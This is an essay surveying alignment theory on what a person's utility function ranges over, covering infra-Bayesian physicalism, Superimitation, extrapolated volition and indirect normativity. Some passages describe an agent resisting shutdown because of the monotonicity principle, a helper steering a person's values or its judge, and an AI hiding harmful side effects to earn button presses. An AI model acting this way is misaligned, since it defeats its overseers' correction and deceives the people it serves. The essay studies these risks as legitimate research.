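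For a selfish agent, *h* is a stretch of life. The agent has experienced *h* if all the sheets in *α* agree on how its own program responds at every point in *h*. The formula is the same, except that *l*(*g*) is now the loss of a complete life:

*L*(*y*, *α*) = minₕ max₉ *l*(*g*), where *h* runs over the experienced stretches, and *g* over the complete lives that begin with *h*.

Suppose losses range from 0 to 10. If the world runs the agent through one full life with a loss of 4, the agent's loss is 4. If the agent dies halfway, its loss is that of the worst way its life could have continued, say 9. If the world also runs a second copy through a life with a loss of 2, the agent's loss falls to 2, and it stays at 2 even if a third copy spends its whole life in agony.

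### More is never worse

The agent is indifferent to the third copy partly because of the formula Kosoy and Appel chose, which they call somewhat arbitrary. But any loss function in their theory must obey the *monotonicity principle*, under which running more computations can never make things worse.

The principle holds because the bridge transform never rules out that a program is running. An infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worst case it can't rule out, so a world that seems to run very little must count as at least as bad as any world that runs more. Suppose one program is a person's pleasant day in a garden and another is the same person's day in a torture cell. The middle column below shows the losses the person would assign. The last column shows the loss the agent uses, which is the highest loss the person assigns to that row or to any row in which the world runs more.

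| What the world runs | Loss the person assigns | Loss the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 9 |
| Only the garden | 1 | 6 |
| Only the cell | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

The person would rather have neither day than both, whereas the agent prefers both and is indifferent between an empty world and one that contains only torture.

The same asymmetry appears in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to an agent that makes quantum measurements. The highest probability that the agent has any given experience is 1, since one can always add a copy of the agent with that experience to the model of the world. The useful quantity is therefore the highest probability that the agent does *not* have the experience.

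For a selfish agent, then, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself are never bad. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish AI to accept being shut down. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding another world is never bad, no matter what happens in it. Most people disagree with these conclusions. Some patients in constant pain want to die, and many prospective parents would rather have no child than one who would only suffer.

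### Four replies

Kosoy and Appel offer four responses. The one they find most plausible is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists. Our ancestors had no need to see themselves as just another part of the universe, and it took us centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special. Perhaps people need a theory that gives them a special place, for instance one that predicts which of several copies "I" will be.

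This is believable, but it implies that the domain doesn't fit people as they are. Kosoy has since described an AI that gives its user such a place. Each of its hypotheses includes a map from physical states to the user's actions and observations, and a loss function over those actions and observations can have any shape. But because the hypotheses again include maps, a simulation can deceive the AI more easily. Kosoy responds that the same simulation would also convince the user.

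Alternatively, the formalism may be wrong. One could change it to keep only the cases in which the world runs as few computations as the agent's beliefs allow. Kosoy and Appel warned in 2021 that this would sidestep the problem and would probably damage the agent's ability to learn.

A stranger reply is that nobody can be sure what death is like, because no agent has died before. An agent that gives some chance to an afterlife will rank death above the worst outcome. If oblivion has a loss of 10 and a life in pain has a loss of 8, a 25 per cent chance of an afterlife with a loss of 0 lowers the expected loss of death to 7.5, less than the 8 for living in pain, so the agent would choose to die. This might describe some believers. But a patient who is certain that death is the end may want to die for that reason, and this account implies that the patient secretly expects an afterlife.

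The last option is to accept the principle and change our minds about worlds that seem worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel add that an AI following the principle would usually serve its user well, because it should rarely have to choose between destroying everything and something even worse. They give one worrying exception, in which an AI that serves several people might create a separate world for each of them, and Alice's world might include atrocities against Bob. Even if the principle seldom changes what an AI does, it could still be wrong about what people want.

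### The conservative bridge transform

In April 2025, Ogren published a repair, the *conservative* bridge transform, and credited Kosoy with the mathematics. It builds on the idea of keeping only the cases in which the world runs as little as possible, and adds what is needed to make the result a consistent belief. The agent now assumes that the world doesn't run a program unless its beliefs require it. In the example of the light, the probability that the world doesn't run the program is now 0.5, whereas the original transform allowed any value up to 0.5.

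The monotonicity principle no longer applies, so the agent can use the person's own losses of 5, 1, 9 and 6. A selfish agent could now average over its copies instead of having to judge its situation by its best-off copy.

The resulting beliefs still follow sensible rules. For example, an agent can't be confident that 7 × 9 = 63 in a world where nothing computes it. And if a factory starts program A only when program B outputs 0, the world must run B, because what the factory physically does depends on B's output.

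The conservative transform has a drawback involving *refinement*. Making a belief more specific should only rule possibilities out, but under this transform it can also add them. In Ogren's counterexample, there is one physical state and one program, which outputs 1 or 2. An agent that knows nothing about the program's output has no reason to think the world runs it, so the conservative transform makes the agent certain that it doesn't. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, only one answer sheet is left, and the world counts as running the program, which the agent had completely ruled out when it knew less.

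Kosoy and Appel predicted this drawback in 2021. The conservative version errs like a doctor who has no evidence of a tumour and reports that there is none. The original transform errs the other way, like a doctor who can never rule a tumour out. The conservative version is clearly better for representing what people want, because it allows a person to prefer an empty world to a terrible one. It is less obvious which mistake is more dangerous for an agent that has to act on incomplete knowledge.

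### A new name and no learning guarantee

Kosoy now calls the theory Formal Computational Realism. The old name was misleading because, on Kosoy's current view, a theory of physics has no meaning until one adds beliefs about computable mathematics, which can be seen as a rejection of physicalism. Kosoy considers two views in academic philosophy the closest to the theory. One is ontic structural realism, which holds that the world fundamentally consists of structure, as Hamlin (2025) explains in *The universal theory of structure*. The other is an informational view that Floridi (2008) develops in *A defence of informational structural realism*.

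Hamlin discusses a "collapse problem" for structural realists, who have trouble distinguishing physical structure from mathematical structure. Kosoy's theory has a way to distinguish them. The correct answer sheet *y* contains every mathematical fact about the programs, and *α* determines which of those facts make a difference to anything physical.

With monotonicity gone, Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest gap. For instrumental reward functions, Kosoy proved that a patient agent's regret per round becomes small. There is no such theorem for an agent whose loss depends on which computations the world runs.

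Kosoy has sketched an agent that first trains on computational experiments alone and then produces a policy for acting in the world. An agent can't in general learn physics safely, because some experiments have irreversible results, but with enough computing power it can learn mathematics by running programs. The agent's regret should shrink as training gets longer, though the sketch so far defines success without proving that any algorithm achieves it. The agent also has to ignore the side effects of its own experiments while it trains, so it would treat a detailed simulation of a person in pain as harmless. This is awkward in a theory where running a computation can itself be good or bad.

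More recent guarantees concern simpler problems. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) both draw on Kosoy's work on bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and observes the results. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies infra-Bayesianism to reinforcement learning. In both settings, an agent receives observations from a separate environment, a separation that Kosoy and Appel's theory was meant to remove. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy lists three other priorities for Kosoy and Appel's group: learning from reusable parts, agents that reason about their own reasoning, and interactions among several agents. Their theory is still the basis of Physicalist Superimitation, which *The Learning-Theoretic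 Agenda* (2023) presents as a possible way to build an AI that learns its user's values and acts on them.

### Simulated kisses and a lost ring

A learning guarantee would not settle whether people value computations. Ogren gives the example of a kiss in a thunderstorm. On this theory, you have had that experience if the world has run your brain's precise response to the kiss, whether in your head or on a supercomputer under Siberia. Ogren counts this as an advantage, because an AI that uses this theory won't simulate a suffering person in detail to find out how they would feel. It can still make a rough guess that the experience would be unpleasant without running the whole program.

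The experience machine is a good test. Suppose a novelist could live Crisp's life A, in the real world, or life B, which feels the same but takes place in a machine. Her own program receives the same inputs in both, so if she cares only about that program, A and B are equally good. If she cares about her readers, A can be better, because the machine may show her letters from readers without running any readers. But if the machine runs her readers, friends and rivals in full detail, a loss function over all these people's programs gives her no reason to prefer A. This fits with Nozick objecting less to a shared tank than to a solitary one, but it doesn't explain why he objected to a shared tank at all.

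The friend who vanished ten years ago is a harder case. Suppose the friend is happy in a coastal town, while a computer runs a miserable version of the friend with the same memories up to the disappearance. Now suppose instead that the computer runs the happy version and the friend in the town is miserable. If the computer simulates the town as well, the world runs the same two lives in both cases. Many people would still care very much which case was real, because they want the person they knew to be well, though someone who cared equally about both versions might not.

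A loss function could distinguish the two cases if it were evaluated on a larger program that simulates the physics of the whole world, including the computer. Kosoy and Appel mention the idea of counting only copies in "baseline reality", but don't work it out. The loss function would then depend on a particular theory of the world's physics, and avoiding that was the main reason for choosing computations as the domain.

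Counting copies is also a problem. Kosoy says that two exact copies of a computation count as one unless both contribute to some larger computation. Suppose a thousand computers run exactly the same hour of agony. Under this rule, switching off 999 of them would achieve nothing, but a person who found the computers would probably start switching them off at once.

Some people also care what a thing is made of or where it has been. Suppose a widow treasures the gold ring her husband gave her at their wedding. A loss function over computations can represent her preference for the original over a perfect replica, because a program that traces the ring back to the wedding differs from one that traces the replica back to a jeweller's workshop. But the theory also treats a detailed enough simulation of that history as equivalent to the history itself. If she dropped the ring in the sea and someone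 offered to simulate a world where she still had it, she would probably decline and try to recover the ring.

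## Defining utility by reference to the person

If the widow who dropped her ring in the sea told a helper that she wants the ring itself, the helper could understand her without knowing whether utility ranges over atoms or computations. This suggests defining a person's utility function as whatever the person values, without choosing a domain. Such a definition still needs a procedure for deriving the function from the person. Some procedures treat the person as a physical object and infer which goals would explain it. Others work out what the person would say after thinking under better conditions.

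### Patterns of cells with goals

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, models the physical world as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes by a fixed rule, as in the Game of Life. Economists usually take agents and their utility functions as given, but the rule specifies neither, so Oesterheld has to infer both from the cells.

A *structure* is a finite block of cells in particular states. The candidates for its utility function *u* are functions over complete histories of the grid. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each candidate for a structure *str* that exists at time *i*:

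*P*(*u* | *str* at *i*) = *P*(*str* at *i* | *u*) · *P*(*u*) / *P*(*str* at *i*).

Oesterheld interprets the first factor on the right by imagining a roughly rational being that chose the structure to maximise *u*. The prior *P*(*u*) can be lower for goals that take longer to describe.

Suppose a row of five cells can hold 32 patterns, and the imagined being picks at random among the patterns that serve its goal. The table shows the result for a pattern that serves every goal listed.

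| Possible goal | Prior probability | Patterns that serve it | Probability given the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glider forms | 0.1 | 2 | 61% |
| Most of the grid dies out | 0.1 | 16 | 8% |
| This row holds exactly this pattern | 0.001 | 1 | 1% |
| No preference | 0.799 | 32 | 30% |

Half of all patterns would make most of the grid die out, so the fact that a pattern does so is weak evidence that this is its goal. Oesterheld gives the example of entropy, which almost everything increases. The goal of having exactly this pattern would explain the pattern perfectly, but it is too contrived to have a high prior.

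The structure's welfare in a history *h* is then Σ *P*(*u* | *str* at *i*) · *u*(*h*). Oesterheld says that there is no actual utility function behind this sum, only the structure, even though the sum looks like an estimate of a hidden quantity.

The formula assumes that utility ranges over complete histories of the physical world, so it is close to the reductive utility that Demski rejects. Applying it to a person would first require restating it in terms of the true laws of physics. Its prior then gives more weight to goals that are short to state in those terms. For the mother in 1300, "my son comes home" would be an enormously long function of quarks, and a short function that she never cared about could score higher.

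Mistaken beliefs also cause trouble. The patient in 1700 asks doctors to bleed him. A well-informed being that wanted health would probably not have chosen him, so his request counts against the hypothesis that he wants to be well, unless the imagined being shares his ignorance. Oesterheld leaves this factor open because it depends on an unsettled theory of rational choice, and adds that no program could compute the formula.

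### Finding the user in a room

Kosoy looks for programs instead of patterns of cells. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes Physicalist Superimitation, since renamed Computational Superimitation, as a plan for an AI that pursues its user's goals better than the user can. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI uses the bridge transform to work out which programs the universe runs. It then uses a measure of agency to find which of those programs are agents.

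Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that rewards exactly that behaviour. Kosoy's measure excludes such explanations by subtracting an explanation's length from how much it explains. Suppose a program feeds a family, no program shorter than 1,000 bits could do so as well, and the goal and beliefs behind its behaviour take 100 bits to describe. Explaining the behaviour by that goal and those beliefs then scores about 900. A utility function that rewards exactly this behaviour takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so it scores about 0.

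The explanation includes beliefs, so it can describe the patient in 1700 as someone who wants health and believes in humours. But as in Jeffrey's theory, beliefs and utilities can change together without affecting any choice, so Kosoy suggests inferring only their product.

The AI also has to find its user among all the agents in the universe, including animals and other AIs. Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with one person, who sees all its output and whom it watches through a camera. This person affects the AI, and responds to it, more directly than any other agent does. If a hypothesis contains no such person, or several, the AI discards it. The AI uses the person's program as it was before the AI could influence it, so the AI has no incentive to change the person. The program also determines what the person would have done in situations that never arose.

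All this assumes that people roughly maximise something. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that most approaches to aligning AI with people make a similar assumption. Kosoy compares it to talking about the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers do successfully although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. The comparison is fair only if the vagueness is harmless. Every reasonable boundary for the sun gives nearly the same centre, but reasonable ways of making a person's choices consistent might give quite different utility functions. Kosoy conjectured that if the same ideal behaviour is optimal for two utility functions, they must be nearly equivalent in the long run. This turned out to be false as stated, though other versions may be true.

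Superimitation also has to assume a domain before it can infer anything. One option is to model the user as caring about which computations the world runs. Until 2025 this required accepting the monotonicity principle, and it still can't represent the widow's wish for her own ring. The other option is to define the user's utility over actions and observations. Kosoy notes that an AI might then have the apparent experience of a person enjoying themselves without that person enjoying anything. Another version, in which the AI acts alongside the user and optimises what the user observes, produces an experience machine.

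### Fred and the diamond

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) relies on the person's judgement. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A and his *volition* is for box B. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives a more everyday example, in which someone asks for orange juice and a friend who finds only lemonade in the refrigerator brings lemonade.

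For harder questions, we have to imagine the person doing more than learning a missing fact. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, had more of the character they wish they had, and had developed further alongside other people. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he hopes to outgrow. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

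Yudkowsky measures how far to trust an extrapolation by its distance, spread and muddle. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. As these grow, an AI should become reluctant to act on the result but should still listen to warnings. If your remote future self would probably care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons you can't follow, that is a poor reason to fill your life with cheesecake but may be a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down.

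The full proposal concerns humanity as a whole and acts where many people's volitions agree. Its treatment of one person is enough to raise the question of what utility ranges over, because Yudkowsky describes in four ways what goes wrong if Fred gets box A: Fred would have been happier opening box B, he would look back and wish he had chosen it, he wanted the box with the diamond in it, and he would have chosen box B if he had known the truth.

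These descriptions agree about Fred's original boxes but can conflict in other cases. Suppose box A contains a glass imitation that Fred will always take for a diamond, and box B contains a diamond that he will always take for glass. He would be happier with box A and would never regret it, but he wanted a diamond and would have chosen box B if he had known what each box contained. A definition based on a person's later satisfaction or regret therefore has the same fault as a utility function over experiences. A definition based on informed choice does better, because the informed Fred would choose between the boxes, not between his later opinions of them.

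### A number and no domain

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tries to define an informed judgement precisely. He starts with a mathematical description of a particular human brain and imagines that person at a terminal with unlimited computing power. The person can reflect, create companions and simulate entire worlds before outputting a number. The AI's goal is to maximise this number.

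The AI can affect the number because the person can simulate worlds like ours, find the AI in them, and see what it does. The AI only has to predict the result, not run the whole process. People can already do this to some extent. For example, they can be fairly sure the person would give a low score to a world full of torture. As one participant observes in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, the proposal seems to answer the question of domain neatly, because its utility function takes no input.

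Defining utility by a person's judgment still leaves open what the person is judging. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano first defines the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be after ideal reflection. He then suggests judging actions instead. A person might have to change a great deal before they could evaluate a whole world, while actions are "close to home". A person judging actions also needs to foresee only the consequences that the AI can foresee.

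But a judge of actions still has to care about something other than actions. If the person whose friend vanished reflects on ordering a forged letter, they will reject the idea because the letter does nothing for the friend. That reason depends on a preference about the friend, which is what the other definitions were meant to describe. Defining utility over actions therefore leaves the judge with the same problem.

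*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* similarly objects that the proposal doesn't specify how anyone would extrapolate values. Christiano defends delegating this to hypothetical researchers because, unlike real ones, they aren't short of time. He never considered the definition an adequate solution, but thought it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results.

Another objection in *Formalizing value extrapolation* is that an AI might not be able to use the definition. Suppose we replace the brain data with a cryptographic code and begin the definition with a gigantic search that recovers the data. The definition still picks out the same number, and we can still predict that torture would score badly, but an AI that can't break the code couldn't work this out from the definition. Christiano suggests that the AI could ask people. The critic doubts that it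 would know what to ask, or that people could answer precisely when they can't define torture.

Christiano later sketched a version that depends on easier predictions. A person judges only what happens to them over the next day and chooses someone to make later judgements, usually their own near-future self. That judge chooses the next one, and so on, until someone in the chain understands enough to evaluate the distant future. Christiano acknowledges that a later judge may conceal an early mistake, because that judge would not exist if the mistake had not been made.

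### Who decides about ghosts?

A person's standards might also settle what to do when one of their concepts turns out to refer to nothing real. Demski thinks no general method should impose an answer on people who have valued ghosts. People have often discovered that something they valued didn't exist, and they think some ways of responding are better than others. A helper should learn which response they *endorse*, which may differ from how they would actually respond. A woman who loses her faith may despair for a month, yet think even then that it is a bad time to decide what matters to her.

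*The Pointer Resolution Problem* illustrates the difficulty with a conversation. An eighteenth-century altruist asks you whether animals have souls. You could explain at length that souls aren't what the altruist really cares about, then move on to theories of welfare. Or you could just say yes, which addresses the concern behind the question. The altruist would then presumably treat animals better, but might also start praying for dead cows. Whether "yes" is a helpful answer depends partly on how much the altruist minds being misled, and comparing the two models of the world can't determine that.

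Wentworth replies to Demski that a general method for finding correspondences probably exists. If natural latents are as common as he expects, the method should rarely return an error like the one it would return for "ghost". Wentworth agrees that no way of handling these errors is obviously correct and that the best solution would need something like Demski's approach for those cases.

So the two largely agree about oaks and ghosts. Concepts like "depressed" are harder, because a method could return a close match and report no error, even though the woman would reject the match once she understood it. If her objection is enough to overrule the match, the correspondence depends on her preferences even where a general method seems to work. A successful method would reduce how often anyone had to ask her, but it wouldn't replace her answer.

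### Whose beliefs should a helper use?

Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018) explains why he wants a helper to have a person's prior as well as their utility function. Suppose the person and the helper share the utility function *U*, but the person has probabilities *P* and the helper has probabilities *Q*. The person ranks plans by the expected value of *U* under *P*, and the helper ranks them by its expected value under *Q*, so they may prefer different plans. The person would also use *P* to decide which helper to switch on, so they would judge the best helper to be one that maximises the expected value of *U* under *P*.

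One critic would be happy with an AI that had the true utility function and somehow knew the truth about the universe, even if it couldn't justify its plans. Demski answers that people would have no reason to trust this AI. It would look overconfident to them, and they might sensibly shut it down. The critic is describing the AI that would in fact do best, while Demski is asking which AI a person has reason to choose.

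A blunter objection is that human beliefs are far too poor to guide a powerful AI. This would be right if the helper had to keep the person's present opinions, but it can update them on evidence. Suppose the patient in 1700 is 99 per cent sure that bleeding cuts the risk of death from 40 per cent to 20, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to the possibility that it raises the risk from 20 per cent to 40. The helper then watches 80 patients. Doctors bleed 40 of them, and 16 die. The other 40 rest, and 8 die. Updating the patient's prior on these results gives a probability of about 96 per cent that bleeding is harmful, so a helper that shares this prior will let him rest.

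For the same reason, Demski thinks that using the person's prior loses nothing if the person would trust the AI's way of learning. A helper that began with that prior would come to trust that way of learning too. But if the patient were *certain* that bleeding works, or thought that demons falsified all medical records, no number of deaths would change the helper's mind. Demski therefore wants the prior that people would endorse on reflection, not one extracted from their behaviour or their brains. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but it makes the person's beliefs, as well as their values, depend on an idealisation.

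In a chapter for the 2026 collection *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer uses a parable to illustrate what could go wrong with a helper that keeps too close to the outlook of those it helps. In the parable, humans serve ants by carrying out immediate tasks for them very well. The humans never develop a theory of infectious disease, so when the colonies begin to collapse, they go on with their tasks and aren't especially troubled.

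Kosoy asks how a helper with the person's prior could do much better than the person. To infer someone's utility and prior from their behaviour, we have to assume that they act nearly as well as their prior allows. A helper with the same utility and prior would then seem unable to do much better.

Kosoy's answer is again better senses and tools, including a computer. The patient's helper saw 80 cases that the patient didn't. Running a program is also a kind of observation, since the helper can learn from its output. Similarly, someone who trusts a chess program can play its moves without understanding them. A computer would help people more than ants, because an ant's prior presumably contains nothing about what a computer's output means.

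### Answers that make themselves correct

If a person's utility is whatever they would conclude on reflection, the definition is no use to them while they reflect. The woman considering a mass for her father, for example, asks what it would be worth to her if there were no souls. By the definition, whether she concludes that it is worth 4 or nothing, her answer would be correct because she reached it. To have a reason for either answer, she has to think about her father and what it means to honour him, not about what she will conclude.

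Reflection can be a good way to find out what someone values without defining what their values are. One critic of indirect normativity argues that we can already describe ways the process might fail, for instance if the judges fell for a world that was attractive but empty. If we can recognise a wrong output, then "human values" can't just mean whatever the process outputs. A defender could reply that the judges can also know about these dangers and take precautions. That makes the process more trustworthy, but precautions against error only make sense if the process could get those values wrong.

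Adding standards for reflection could also avoid the circle. Yudkowsky would ask whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before asking what that volition is. But Fred answers using another desire, and the same question arises about that one. Demski accepts this regress. For any rule about what someone should want, one can doubt whether they are applying it properly, so he proposes that a helper learn the person's standards at every level. This is no more circular than ordinary thinking, in which people use some of their standards to revise others. However, the helper never reaches a finished utility function whose domain it could inspect.

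### Changing the judge

A helper judged by someone's verdict may find it easier to change the verdict than to do what the person wants. Wentworth's example is an AI that learns to maximise how often he presses a button. If he promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design, the AI may understand perfectly what he wants and still give him a design with side effects he won't notice until later.

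The problem remains if the helper serves goals instead of button presses, as long as its actions can affect which goals it learns. Suppose it will serve whichever of two goals a woman ends up endorsing, and can achieve a utility of 10 under the first and 4 under the second. It has a reason to steer her towards the first. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when some kinds of agents have a motive like this, and constructs an "indifferent" agent that doesn't. In the woman's case, subtracting 6 from the helper's utility whenever she endorsed the first goal would remove the motive. But the helper would then also have no reason to protect her from an advertiser who steered her towards that goal.

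Kosoy and Christiano both define utility by a judge that the AI cannot influence. Superimitation uses the person's program as it was before the AI arrived. That program includes how they would respond to arguments they haven't heard, so someone still has to choose which arguments count. Arbital allows only arguments that don't hack the person's brain, but people can disagree about whether a moving speech persuades its audience or manipulates it.

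Christiano's judge is hypothetical, so the AI can't send them messages. A critic in *Formalizing value extrapolation* worries the AI might influence the judge anyway. If the judge predicts what the AI will do, the AI can choose its behaviour with that prediction in mind, and might get the judge to define a number that is easy to maximise. Another participant suggests the judge should ignore the AI until they know enough to study it safely.

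### Alone or with the family

The result also depends on the conditions of reflection. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate a person who makes every decision alone in a padded cell, while Christiano begins with one person at a terminal. One critic compares this to kidnapping somebody and giving them the rest of their life to answer a moral question. They might become ill or resentful and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano expects the person to make the place pleasant and create some company. But he admits that people who discovered they were hypothetical might change their minds about how much hypothetical people matter. If their values were partly selfish, they might also direct the AI to benefit them instead of the living person they were modelled on.

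A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggests that people's moral views depend largely on their surroundings, including what earns them status, because their basic norms seem to leave most of those views undetermined. Many people may even want to protect their present views from further reflection. If they do, extrapolating their views only as they wish would change those views very little.

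Suppose the woman would value the mass at 4 in a world without souls if she thought about it with her family, and at 0 if she thought about it alone. As in the two earlier cases, the expected values are 4.8 and 1, so at a cost of 2 she should pay for the mass after the family discussion and refuse after thinking alone. The average of the two expected values is 2.9, which favours paying, but weighting them equally is a choice about how to idealise her. Yudkowsky's AI would detect a large spread between the two values and wait, and no mass would be held in the meantime.

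She may be able to say now which verdict she would trust. If she prefers to decide with her family because he was their father too, a helper can act on that as part of her present values. If she has no preference between the two ways of deciding, asking what she would want on reflection gives two answers, and nothing about her as she is now makes either one right.
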